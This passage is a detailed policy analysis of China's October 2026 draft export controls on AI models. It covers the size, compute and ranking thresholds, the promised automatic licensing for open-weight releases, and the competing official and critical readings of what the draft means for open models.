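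China's approach also depends partly on destination. Yuyuan Tantian describes transparent, non-discriminatory standards that other countries could learn from, but the ministry has promised additional support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This favors a group of countries, though much more mildly than a ban on everyone else would. Yuyuan Tantian also says the system should let regulators identify and cut off particular transfers that threaten national security, and give China more say in the global contest over technology. Objective thresholds determine which exports officials review, but officials could still treat recipients differently.

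### Open weights and safety testing

Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open weights let more people judge whether a model is dangerous. It says Washington assumes that AI is safe only when a few trusted parties hold it. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, it replies, but testing one does not require retraining it. With open weights, universities, small companies and government bodies around the world can look for dangerous behaviour, reproduce each other's findings and build safety tools at fairly low cost.

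Much of this is right. A researcher who has the weights can keep one version fixed, run the same dangerous request thousands of times and examine the calculations inside the model. They can also fine-tune it to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. With API access, the operator decides how many requests to allow and can replace the model halfway through the study. Outside researchers also usually can't see the internal calculations. Testing the largest models still takes several data-centre chips, but many more institutions can afford that than can afford to train such a model.

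But finding a fault in an open model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who wants help with malicious code can use the same fine-tuning methods to remove the safeguards. The ministry gave AI-written malicious code as a main reason for the new controls, so it evidently doesn't think wide access solves every safety problem. An official who accepted Yuyuan Tantian's argument would have good reason to approve most open releases quickly, but might still hesitate over a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

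## The critics: a curb now or a power kept for later

A licence requirement would give officials their first routine chance to delay an open release. Some critics think the draft already makes Chinese AI less open, because labs will publish less, or later, even if officials approve everything. Others expect releases to continue for now but think Beijing is preparing the means to stop them later if it wants to.

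If the draft controls are a curb now, evidence of delayed or missing models should emerge fairly soon. The view that Beijing is keeping a power for later is much harder to disprove, because even two years of prompt approvals would be consistent with it.

### The case that the draft already curbs openness

This argument rests on how the draft would change the law. Before October, a lab could upload a model the day it was finished. Under the draft, the developer of a very large model would break the law by doing so before it received a licence, however quickly the ministry issued one. The Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times said companies can still export restricted technologies "in a compliant manner", but open releases did not previously have to meet that condition.

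Which models are affected also matters more than how many, as the title of DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests. Suppose Chinese labs publish 200 models in a year and only six need a licence. Officials could truthfully say that 97% needed no licence, but the other six might be the ones that most foreign cloud companies wanted to host.

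Finally, a cautious lab has reason to hold back even when the law would let it publish. It can't recall the weights if officials later decide that the model needed a licence or contained core data. If it holds back unnecessarily, it loses some publicity and foreign users, but its executives don't get in trouble with the government. A vague rule gives labs more reason to hold back, and the top-ten test is vague about strong new models, where labs would most need clarity.

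Several people have made parts of this case. TechRepublic reported that industry participants warned regulators during the summer that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the adoption of Chinese models abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, judged that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. He was writing two weeks before the draft came out, so he was forecasting policy rather than interpreting the text. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said that the registration duty already reaches beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and company sales.

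In the same article, however, Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics said that in most cases an export control is not an export ban. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that observers had been predicting a forced retreat from openness since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, yet the open releases had kept coming.

Some news coverage made the new system look more restrictive than it is. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported that the two companies had "won state approval", but they had completed a registration, which the ministry has no stated procedure for refusing. The critics will have a much better case if the ministry starts treating registrations as requests for permission, but two registrations completed within a week don't suggest that it is doing so.

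The draft would be a legal curb, because it would add a condition to the most important open releases. But its effect on labs' behaviour is unproven, since nobody has yet identified a model that a lab held back because of it.

### The case that Beijing is keeping a power for later

Catherine Thorbecke states the other view most clearly in her column in The Straits Times. Its summary line reads, "Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can." Thorbecke writes that China spent most of two years getting the world hooked on cheap, open models before surprising everyone with the proposed controls.

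In early 2025, a threat to withhold Chinese models would have worried few people, because few had built anything on them. The threat is more powerful once thousands of companies have done so. It also remains more powerful if Beijing doesn't carry it out, since users who lose access will switch to other models and won't come back quickly. On this view, the smooth registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax are to be expected and are no evidence of what officials would do in a crisis.

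A good objection, though, is that Beijing could already stop exports before October, so it is unclear what the draft adds. The Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry temporarily restrict a technology that is not on any list, if the State Council agrees.

A licensing system would mostly make the state's existing power to restrict exports easier to use. An emergency restriction needs cabinet approval and would be widely reported. Under licensing, a provincial official can ask a lab for more documents, and the public may never hear about it. The ministry would also know in advance which models were about to be exported. Foreigners would learn that open release now depends on the state's consent, which they may not have understood from a clause in a trade law.

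Webster's article suggests why a government might want such a power without having decided to use it. In July 2026, Xi Jinping offered four views on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One was that "we must … encourage open source and openness", and the next was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Some listeners took the first as a final decision for open weights, but Webster concluded that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet settled the balance. Webster traces the pairing to a 2014 speech in which Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's rules on generative AI also call for equal emphasis on both. A July podcast from the consultancy Trivium China similarly described the speech as a commitment to open source combined with tighter regulation.

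A licence that officials issue almost automatically fits this undecided position well. It lets the releases continue while the government makes up its mind.

Officials have reportedly considered going further. According to Gradient Flow, the options in the closed-door talks that began in June ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, predicted three tiers. Labs would release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

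The October draft also has three tiers, but it differs from the forecast in ways that favour the official side. The ministries promise automatic licences for open releases in the middle tier, where Cheung and Wang expected a review. Models fall into the top tier because of what they were trained on or what they are for. No entry bans a model simply for being too capable, although the entry on malicious code might come close for a model that is very good at hacking. To keep an ordinary flagship model at home, officials would have to refuse its licence or move it to the prohibited section, and either step would be simpler once the model was on the list.

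Fewer people hold this view than a newspaper search might suggest, because the columns Thorbecke writes for Bloomberg Opinion also run elsewhere. Bloomberg's legal news site carried *Why China Can't Quit 'Open' AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) on 16 April, and three days later the Taipei Times printed a column on the same subject with her Bloomberg byline (Thorbecke, 2026). The October column therefore counts as one person's judgement, wherever it appears. An explainer from India's Economic Times, which ChinaTechNews.com reposted as *China won't stop its AI from going global*, separately concluded that Beijing is not necessarily trying to stop the spread of its models but wants to keep control over how they are exported. Reuters, as quoted by Token Runner, also said that excluding API access could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad "while giving Beijing greater oversight".

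All three newsrooms worked from the same draft and the same ministry answers, and none had a document showing that officials intend to cut anyone off. Their agreement is good evidence that the text creates a usable power, but only weak evidence of what Beijing intends to do with it.

### Would a lab publish less?

The distinction between a curb and a reserved power is less clear in practice than on paper if people change their behaviour because of a power that nobody has used.

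Suppose a Chinese lab has almost finished a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. If the draft takes effect, the lab can apply for an automatic licence and publish the weights, or it can sell API access and never apply. Suppose also that publishing would bring it 10 million yuan more than API access alone, through publicity and wider use, but an application that went wrong would cost it 90 million. The lab should publish only if it thinks the chance of that happening is below 10%. If publishing were worth 60 million yuan more, the threshold would rise to 40%.

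These figures are invented, but they show that the same unused power could deter one lab from releasing its model openly and have no effect on another. A lab whose business depends on openness will apply for a licence and wait for the decision, while one already considering closing its best model may treat the licence requirement as another reason to do so.

It isn't obvious, though, what would cost the lab 90 million yuan. A slow licence need not delay the product, since the lab can open its API on launch day and upload the weights once it has the licence. This makes applying much less costly. The bigger danger is probably that officials reviewing the application would ask where the training data came from and conclude that some of it was core data, which would turn a restricted model into a prohibited one. A lab that isn't sure what is in its data might prefer not to apply.

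Most labs seem more likely to delay the open release until some time after the API launch than to stop releasing open models altogether. Some might keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters. An unusual number of models at 1.8 or 1.9 trillion would be decent evidence of a chilling effect, since there is no engineering reason to stop there. A lab could not avoid the top-ten test in the same way without building a worse model.

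The behaviour of labs since October gives the critics little support. MiniMax registered models it had not yet published, which a company planning to retreat would be unlikely to do. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian said that AI companies could continue commercialisation "as usual" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). But this evidence is early, because the labs had probably trained these models, and decided to publish them, before they saw the draft. Models whose training began after 16 October will be a better test, and most of those will appear in 2027.

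Even then, observers will have to separate the effect of the rules from ordinary business decisions. In April, two months before the reported talks began, Thorbecke was already describing Alibaba's retreat from openness as it looked for ways to offset its costs. Closing its most advanced models and charging for them was one way to escape the industry's price war. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had always kept its models closed. Thorbecke nevertheless expected China's open systems to dominate for years. If Alibaba keeps its next flagship closed, that will be weak evidence that the draft had an effect. The evidence would be stronger if a lab that had published everything began to withhold only the models above the thresholds.

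### Would a foreign company choose differently?

Beijing will probably not use its power to stop releases this year, but that power can still matter a lot to a company that has to plan for five years. A Brazilian insurer, for example, might want a base model for its claims department and expect to keep the system for that long. It can keep using the copy it has downloaded, but it would like a better version every year or so. If the chance that Beijing stops the releases is 5% in any one year, the chance that they continue through all five years is 77%. At 10% a year, it falls to 59%.

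The insurer can still use Chinese models and prepare for a cutoff by keeping its training examples and test cases in a form that works with other models and trying out a replacement once a year. If the releases stopped, it would then have to fine-tune another model but not rebuild the whole system. An insurer that needs only a small model has even less to worry about, because most small models would never require a licence.

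The law firm Baker McKenzie was giving this sort of advice in the summer, before the draft existed. It suggested that companies assess the risk of losing AI models or services to geopolitical events or policy changes. Possible steps included using several models, separating systems in China from those in the United States, and preparing an open-weight model as a fallback. So companies do respond to powers that governments might use. But the advice wasn't only about China, and it treated open weights as a way to reduce the risk. After Washington cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, a buyer could reasonably conclude that a downloadable Chinese model is still safer than an American one available only as a service.

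The unused power will therefore probably lead careful companies to change how they build their systems more than which model they choose. Each company that prepares a replacement becomes harder to threaten, so displaying the power more openly may make it less useful to Beijing.

Governments also react to unused powers. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, thought the draft showed how fragile the trade truce with the United States was and warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions. Labs and users could then lose access to each other even if Beijing had never used its new power.

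These points weaken the distinction between the two criticisms, but the criticisms still call for different remedies. If the main problem is that the controls would restrict exports now, the ministries could solve most of it by raising the thresholds or exempting all open releases. If the problem is that officials could use the power later, higher thresholds would help only until officials lowered them again. Foreign users would then need firmer protection, such as a short legal deadline after which a licence counts as granted.

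### Where the official and critical readings part

Officials and critics agree on most of the text. Their disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

1. **Which models do the thresholds catch?** If they catch only a few giants that hardly anyone abroad can run, the official claim that most AI stays free is a fair description. If they catch the models that foreign companies actually build on, it is misleading.
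2. **Can officials refuse or delay an automatic licence?** If they must issue it within days, open release has gained a form to fill in. If they can ask for more information indefinitely, the procedure amounts to a veto.
3. **Does Beijing gain more from open models than it risks?** A government that benefits from their spread has little reason to use the new power outside a crisis. Its interest could change if the models become more dangerous or China needs foreign users less.
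4. **How much would users abroad lose if new releases stopped?** If they could switch to comparable models within a few months, the power would give Beijing little leverage. If they could not, even a small chance of its use should worry them now.

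## Which Chinese models the thresholds would catch

The draft would catch few Chinese models, but they include some of the strongest. Five days after the draft came out, Rong Zhihui applied its tests to Chinese models in an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang and counted three with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong puts it in the global top ten.

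The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are already public, so the rules would mainly affect their successors. Baidu, by contrast, has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. It could keep selling access to the model abroad, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

This classification is Rong's; the ministry has named no models. Token Runner went through the annex item by item but could not confirm which models would qualify. Anyone can compare a published parameter count with the limit, but checking compute and rank takes more work.

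### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per active weight for each token. Two come from multiplying the weight by a number and adding the result to a sum. About four more come from working backwards through the model's layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

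A model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active on any one token, would take an estimated 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12), or about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, to train on 40 trillion tokens. That is about a seventh of the compute limit, but the developer would still need a licence because of the model's size. To reach 10^26 FLOP on the same number of tokens, a model would need about 417 billion active parameters.

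The formula leaves out some of the training, most importantly reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers specify which stages count. The distinction would hardly matter for the model above, because the later stages would have to use about six times as much compute as the first to bring the total to 10^26.

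Few Chinese labs could easily spare the computing power for a run that large. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, and a big training run might get 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, but only 42 days to train the model in the example. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, writes that Chinese labs still want more high-end chips but have restructured around the shortage.

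Labs short of chips therefore have good reason to build huge models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. This is why the size limit already catches Chinese models and the compute limit probably doesn't.

### The leading open-weight models

The compute figures in the table are rough estimates. They assume that 2–6% of a model's parameters are active at a time and that it trained on 30–50 trillion tokens. The first range fits earlier models such as DeepSeek-V3, which activated 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which activated 32 billion of about a trillion. The second range is more of a guess, based on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 in 2025. An asterisk marks an inferred or uncertain parameter count, and a dash means there is no confirmed ranking.

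| Model | Total parameters | Estimated compute (10^25 FLOP; the limit is 10) | Reported rank | Tests it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | At least 2.8 trillion* | At least 1.0 | – | Size |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.0–5.0 | Third among model families, July 2026 | Size and rank |
| Qwen3.8-Max | About 3.5 trillion* | 1.3–6.3 | – | Size |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.6–2.9 | Top ten, October 2026 | Rank |
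| GLM-5.3 | About 0.7 trillion, if unchanged since GLM-5* | 0.3–1.3 | – | Rank, if it places high enough |
| MiniMax's current models | About 0.2 trillion, if unchanged since M2* | 0.1–0.4 | – | Rank, if they place high enough |

AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, gives Kimi K3's size and reports that independent evaluators ranked it behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on several composite benchmarks. K3.1 Pro must be at least as large, since People's Daily called it the largest open model in the world.

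The 3.5 trillion figure for Qwen is less reliable. It comes from TMTPost's August article *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, which also misattributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI. But Rong agrees that Qwen3.8-Max has more than 2 trillion parameters, which is enough for the size test. If the 3.5 trillion figure is right, either K3.1 Pro is even larger or Alibaba hasn't published the full-size Qwen.

Qwen3.8-Max is also the most likely of these models to be near the compute limit. The largest model in Alibaba's first Qwen3 release, in April 2025, activated about 9% of its parameters, more than the table assumes. At that share, a model with 3.5 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would use 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just short of the limit. But Alibaba has since built models that activate a much smaller share, such as Qwen3-Next, which activates 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters, so Qwen3.8-Max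 probably used far fewer operations than that. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also estimates that no Chinese model released so far passes 10^26.

The table supports the critics' worry that the draft would restrict the models foreign cloud companies most want to host. In August, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that Chinese developers had made four of the five best-performing open-weight models.

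### Where the compute limit came from

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to the US government on any model trained with more than that many operations. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, then the best-known model, had used about 2 × 10^25, so officials were looking ahead to the next generation.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had used the same figure in its AI Diffusion rule, which covered even model weights that foreign developers produced with American chips (Caixin Global, 2025). That rule lasted only until May, according to the newsletter AI Central, so the US has twice adopted and dropped the limit that China now proposes.

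In answers that Wallstreetcn published, the Chinese ministry's spokesperson said only that China had drawn on common international practice. The familiar number makes the draft look less unusual, though the US government first used that number only to decide who had to file reports.

If the compute limit catches no Chinese model today, it may be meant for future ones. A lab with more chips could train a 1.5-trillion-parameter model that uses a third of its weights on every token. Training would pass 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens, while the model stayed well below the size limit.

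### Which top ten?

The annex does not name the "mainstream public evaluations" it refers to, and such evaluations measure success in different ways. Some count correct answers to fixed questions. In others, people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Still others combine many tests into one index. A model that is very good at mathematics may do badly in a popular vote, where people also reward friendly and well-formatted answers.

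Even a single ranking can be disputed when scores are close. In *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues scored 2025 models on reasoning that involves more than text. Alibaba's Qwen 3 came tenth with 81 points, and three other Chinese models tied for eleventh with 80, so under the draft a one-point difference would decide which developers needed a licence. The same problem applies to current models.

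The same table lists some models more than once because the researchers tested them in different modes. GPT-5 is both first and joint fourth, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro is joint fourth and joint eighth. If each model counts only once, the three Chinese models move up from eleventh to ninth, into the top ten. Qwen 3 came tenth in its ordinary mode but joint 17th in its thinking mode, so a lawyer could argue that it falls inside or outside the top ten.

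AKE's report that Kimi K3 ranked third "among all model families" raises a similar problem. A ranking by family gives all of OpenAI's related versions one place, while a ranking by version can give them four or five. Chinese models are therefore more likely to make the top ten when evaluators rank by family.

The choice of language matters too, because the draft will probably catch more Chinese models if Chinese-language evaluations count as mainstream than if officials look only at the English-language leaderboards that foreign buyers read. In a text-only test in Chinese, the same Hong Kong researchers ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro first overall, ahead of GPT-5, though OpenAI's o3 did best on basic logic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on reasoning about situations.

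The definition refers to evaluations, whereas traffic figures mostly show which models people find useful for the price. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. A usage test would catch all four, even any that people chose mainly for their low price. Read in its ordinary sense, the definition should cover them only if they also score well in evaluations.

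It's less clear who makes the final decision. Exporters judge for themselves whether the interim registration covers them, and will presumably make the first judgement under the final rules too. But a lab could cite a leaderboard that ranks its model 14th while an official cites one that ranks it sixth. The ministries could avoid most of these disputes by naming a few evaluations and setting a date each quarter on which the rankings count.

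### In at ninth, out at eleventh

The top-ten test would catch only a handful of Chinese models however much the field improves, because American companies will hold several of the ten places in each ranking. The size limit, by contrast, would catch every Chinese flagship if they all grew to 3 trillion parameters next year.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 300 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the compute limit, and the model is less than a sixth of the size limit. But the training data is excellent and the model ranks ninth on a leading evaluation, so the lab needs a licence to export it. When two stronger models appear, it drops to eleventh and the lab no longer needs a licence.

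A model can fall out of the top ten quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines benchmark results into a single index, found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A model can stay in the top ten for much longer than it stays first, but one that enters in ninth place drops out once two others overtake it.

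Dropping out of the top ten makes no difference to a model whose weights are already public, but it matters to a lab that has launched an API and not yet released the weights. Such a lab could launch in March, fall out of the top ten by June and then publish the weights without a licence. The ranking test therefore gives labs a reason to delay release, though waiting would not bring a model with 2.8 trillion parameters under the size limit.

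The words "at the time of export" also leave a gap. A lab that uploads its weights on launch day could argue that its model isn't in any top ten because it has no public ranking yet. The ministries are very unlikely to have intended this exemption, and they may well close the gap in the final text. As drafted, the test would apply most clearly to labs that offer a model through an API before releasing its weights, since the model could be ranked by then.

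### Staying below the limits

A lab can't get under the size limit just by making the file smaller. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a full byte halves the file size, but the model still has the same number of parameters.

Pruning reduces a model's parameter count. Many large models contain hundreds of groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A developer could cut a 2.8-trillion-parameter model to 1.9 trillion by removing the experts that contribute least. The model would probably get worse, especially on rare subjects and languages, and the developer might have to train it further to recover the lost performance.

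A lab starting from scratch could instead build a model with fewer total parameters but more active ones. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 120 billion of them active, would take about 2.9 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. It would be under both fixed limits but would need twice as much compute to train as the 2.5-trillion-parameter example, and more to run. Labs short of chips will probably use that extra compute to avoid applying for a licence only if licences turn out to be slow or uncertain.

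To stay out of the top ten without making its model worse, a lab would have to prevent evaluators from testing it. But once a model is available through an API, anyone can test it and publish the score.

### Do fine-tuned and distilled versions inherit a restriction?

Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers mention derivatives, but the tests make clear whether some of them would be covered.

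The easiest case is a bank in Mumbai that downloads Kimi K3 and trains it further on its own documents. The original weights are public and the retrained weights were never in China, so there is no Chinese export to control.

If a company in Shanghai does the same work for the bank, the new weights do leave China. The model still has 2.8 trillion weights, so it meets the size test, and the company hasn't made this version public. The company could argue that nearly all of its technology was already in the public domain. An official could answer that the exclusion covers only what the developer published.

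The company can avoid this problem by leaving Kimi K3's own weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, known as an adapter, which might have a few billion parameters. It then sends only the adapter to Mumbai, where the bank combines it with the public model. The adapter is far below the size limit, and the bank ends up with much the same system.

A distilled model is a new, usually smaller model trained on a larger model's answers. If a lab uses Qwen3.8-Max to train a student model with 70 billion parameters, the student has its own weights, so on a plain reading only its own parameters count. It could still reach the top ten through its own performance. The compute test is less clear, because the lab might also have to count the operations used to generate the training answers, or even those used to train Qwen3.8-Max.

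The data entries are more likely to carry over. A model trained on "important data" keeps most of what it learned from that data after fine-tuning. A small model can also become restricted if a Chinese company fine-tunes it on such data for a foreign customer. A distilled model is harder to classify because it was trained only on its teacher model's answers, though those may repeat some of the sensitive material.

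The European Union faced a similar problem under its AI Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission generally treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A similar rule in the Chinese Catalogue would make clear that most fine-tuned versions of public models do not count as new models, since fine-tuning normally uses a tiny fraction of the original compute.

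## Whether automatic licensing is a formality or a veto

A lab whose model meets one of the tests will want to know how long a licence takes and whether officials can refuse it. The rules for ordinary licences cover both points, but the ministries have so far said little about automatic licensing beyond promising that it will be fast.

### The ordinary licence, step by step

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou wants to license the weights of a restricted model to a cloud company in Brazil. Under China's technology import and export regulations, and the ministries' more detailed rules from 2009, it would go through five steps:

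1. The lab applies to the commerce department of its province, Zhejiang.
2. Commerce officials check whether the export fits China's trade and industrial policy and its international commitments. Science officials check whether it endangers national security and fits science policy. They have 30 working days to decide.
3. If they approve, the lab gets a letter of intent. Only then may it negotiate in substance and sign a contract with the Brazilian company.
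4. The lab submits the letter, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical documents it will send, and proof of both companies' legal status. Officials check that the contract is genuine and decide within 15 working days.
5. The lab receives the licence, and the contract takes effect the same day.

Officials can refuse at step 2 or step 4. Even if they approve both times, the two time limits, which JETRO also lists, add up to nine weeks, and the contract talks take additional time. A rival could easily publish a better model in the meantime.

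The ordinary system also relies on other offices to catch exporters who skip these steps. In the answers ifeng carried, the spokesperson told solar companies they would need the licence to deal with customs, banks, the tax office and the foreign-exchange authorities. A lab that uploads a free model doesn't go through customs or receive payment from abroad, so nobody at a port or a bank would notice that it had no licence. The system would depend much more on labs obeying the rules, or on punishing them afterwards.

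Provincial officials may soon have more to review. The Catalogue had 24 prohibited and 110 restricted entries after the 2023 revision, according to KPMG's *中国商务部修订出口管制技术目录，并发布技术进出口许可办事指南* (2024). The changes the commerce ministry described in its July 2025 answers to the press reduced these to 23 and 109. The October draft would raise them to 37 and 135. Chinese researchers have already called the Catalogue's management "weak" and described the system as opaque and slow, according to a digest of Trivium's work on the website Personal Learnings. An automatic procedure would spare officials some of the extra work, which may be part of its appeal to them.

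### What "automatic" means in Chinese trade law

The term "automatic licensing" comes from trade in goods. China's Foreign Trade Law has long let the commerce ministry require automatic licences for some goods that companies may trade freely, so that officials can monitor how much enters or leaves the country. If a trader applies before going through customs, officials must grant the licence. The term has much the same meaning in World Trade Organization rules on import licensing, which require officials to approve every complete application immediately if they can, and within ten working days at most.

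The law has had no automatic licensing for technology. Companies register their contracts when they export freely tradable technologies and go through the review when they export restricted ones. The draft would apply a procedure designed for unrestricted goods to technologies that the state has just decided to restrict.

On a strict reading, the two ministries can't drop the review, because the State Council's regulations require it for every restricted technology and outrank the ministries' list. The ministries could make the review so short that no lab notices it, or ask the State Council to change the regulations. But they are free to leave a technology off the list altogether, so the exclusion for public models is legally more secure than the promise about new models.

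The table compares the three procedures.

| | Ordinary technology licence | Automatic licence for goods | Automatic licence promised for open AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Restricted technology | Freely tradable goods | Restricted technology |
| Can officials refuse a complete application? | Yes | No | Not settled |
| Time limit | 30 working days, then 15 | 10 working days for imports | Almost as soon as the lab reports |
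| Contract with a named foreign party | Required | Required for imports | Not settled |

The official wording doesn't settle the matter either. The spokesperson said that "automatic licensing *and other* facilitation measures" would apply to open-sourcing, which leaves room for some other kind of easier treatment. Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers who took part in the discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technologies and 争取获得许可, roughly "try to obtain permission". That phrase suggests officials could refuse, but Liu was speaking about restricted technologies in general, most of which would go through the ordinary procedure.

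The biomedical part of the draft is clearer. China's Ministry of Commerce promises automatic licensing for agreements that license biomedical technology to a foreign partner without transferring ownership, so a drug company can tell whether its deal qualifies. The spokesperson attached no condition to open-sourcing AI. Perhaps every open release will qualify, or perhaps the ministry hasn't written the conditions yet.

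### Refusals, delays, conditions and revocation

China's Administrative Licensing Law, which covers licences of all kinds, fills some of the gaps. Officials who refuse a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. They can't lawfully stall a lab with repeated requests for documents, because they must list everything missing at once within five working days. If they don't, the application counts as accepted for review.

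In practice, this protects a lab less than it seems to. The general deadline excludes time spent on a legally required expert review, and a huge model trained on text that nobody has fully catalogued seems an obvious candidate for one. A lab is also unlikely to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next model. And officials can informally ask a lab not to apply yet, which leaves it with no refusal to appeal.

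Treating a licence as granted when officials miss a deadline would help most. Chinese law already does this for renewals if a company applies in time and officials don't answer before the licence expires. The ministries could ask the State Council for the same rule for open releases, with a limit of, say, five working days. Officials would then have to object in writing within that time or allow the release.

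Conditions on an export licence are a less obvious danger. If officials approved a release on the condition that the lab keep users in certain countries from downloading the model, the lab could no longer use a permissive licence such as MIT. The ministry would have granted the export licence, but the model would no longer be open in the usual sense. A condition that the lab wait two months after launching its API would do less damage, though foreign companies that host the models themselves would always be two months behind.

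Under the general law, officials can withdraw a lawful licence if circumstances change greatly and the public interest requires it, though they must compensate the holder for its losses. Withdrawal would have the least effect on the model itself, because officials could make the lab take down its download page but couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

An open release is harder to approve quickly than most exports because there are no later shipments for officials to stop. If something goes wrong after an official licenses a machine-tool design to a factory in Vietnam, the official can still stop shipments of drawings and spare parts. If officials mean to prevent dangerous models from spreading, they have to examine a model before the lab publishes it, and "export almost as soon as it is reported" leaves them very little time. They can keep the promise of speed for ordinary flagships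 only if they trust the lab's declaration or have already examined the model under some other rule.

### Provinces and the centre

ChinaTalk points out that provincial governments administer these licences but that the central government has stepped in on prominent cases. Three provincial-level commerce departments would handle most of the important models, because Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing, MiniMax is in Shanghai, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou.

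Provincial governments are proud of their AI companies and have good reason to process applications quickly. But a provincial official may not want to be the only person who approved the world's largest open model. Asking the ministry in Beijing would be safer, but it could take a day or a month. Licensing is therefore more likely to be a formality for a mid-sized model ranked ninth than for a famous flagship, even if both go through the same procedure.

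The commerce ministry runs the interim registration itself, so the central government won't have to wait for a province to notify it. The ministry will probably want to keep getting information about the field directly once licensing begins.

### A model becomes public only by being published

The exclusion for public technology is hard to apply to new open models, because a model becomes public only when the lab uploads it, and that upload is the export that needs a licence. A lab could argue that the controls never apply to open releases, because the model is public as soon as it is exported.

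The argument that uploading a model takes it outside the rules probably fails. In the same answer, the spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing and an exclusion for technology *already* (已) made public. If uploading were enough to qualify for the exclusion, no open release would need a licence, and the promise of automatic ones would be pointless. Both statements make sense if officials look at the model's status just before the upload, when it isn't public yet and the lab therefore needs a licence.

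Publishing at home first might not get a lab around this. The lab could put the weights on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, and declare them public before anyone copied them to Hugging Face. But people abroad can download from ModelScope too, so the first upload already sends the technology out of China. If the lab admitted only users in China, officials could reply that a file with restricted access isn't in the public domain. A technical paper doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes public only the methods it describes, and nobody can recover the weights from it.

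It's less clear what happens if a lab publishes without a licence. The authorities could punish the lab, in serious cases under criminal law. But the weights would be public through an open-source release, and the announcement's exclusion for such releases doesn't require them to be lawful. A company in Jakarta that downloaded the weights would hold a copy beyond Beijing's practical reach. A second Chinese company that wanted to install the same model for a foreign customer would have a harder time, since officials probably wouldn't want one lab's offence to exempt everyone else from the controls. The final text could close this gap by adding "lawfully" to the exclusion.

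### A form that asks who is receiving the model

The interim registration form doesn't suit an open release, which has no particular recipient, is available everywhere at once and is usually free. A lab can't file a separate form for every person who will download its model.

A lab could enter Hugging Face, which stores the file, as the recipient and the United States as the destination. This would be accurate, but it would make a worldwide release look like an export to an American company. If relations with Washington worsened, an official sorting registrations by country would find many of China's open models under "United States". The lab could instead enter "the public" as the recipient, "worldwide" as the destination, and zero as the value. The ministry evidently accepted something similar from DeepSeek and MiniMax, but it has published no guidance, and neither company has explained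 what it wrote.

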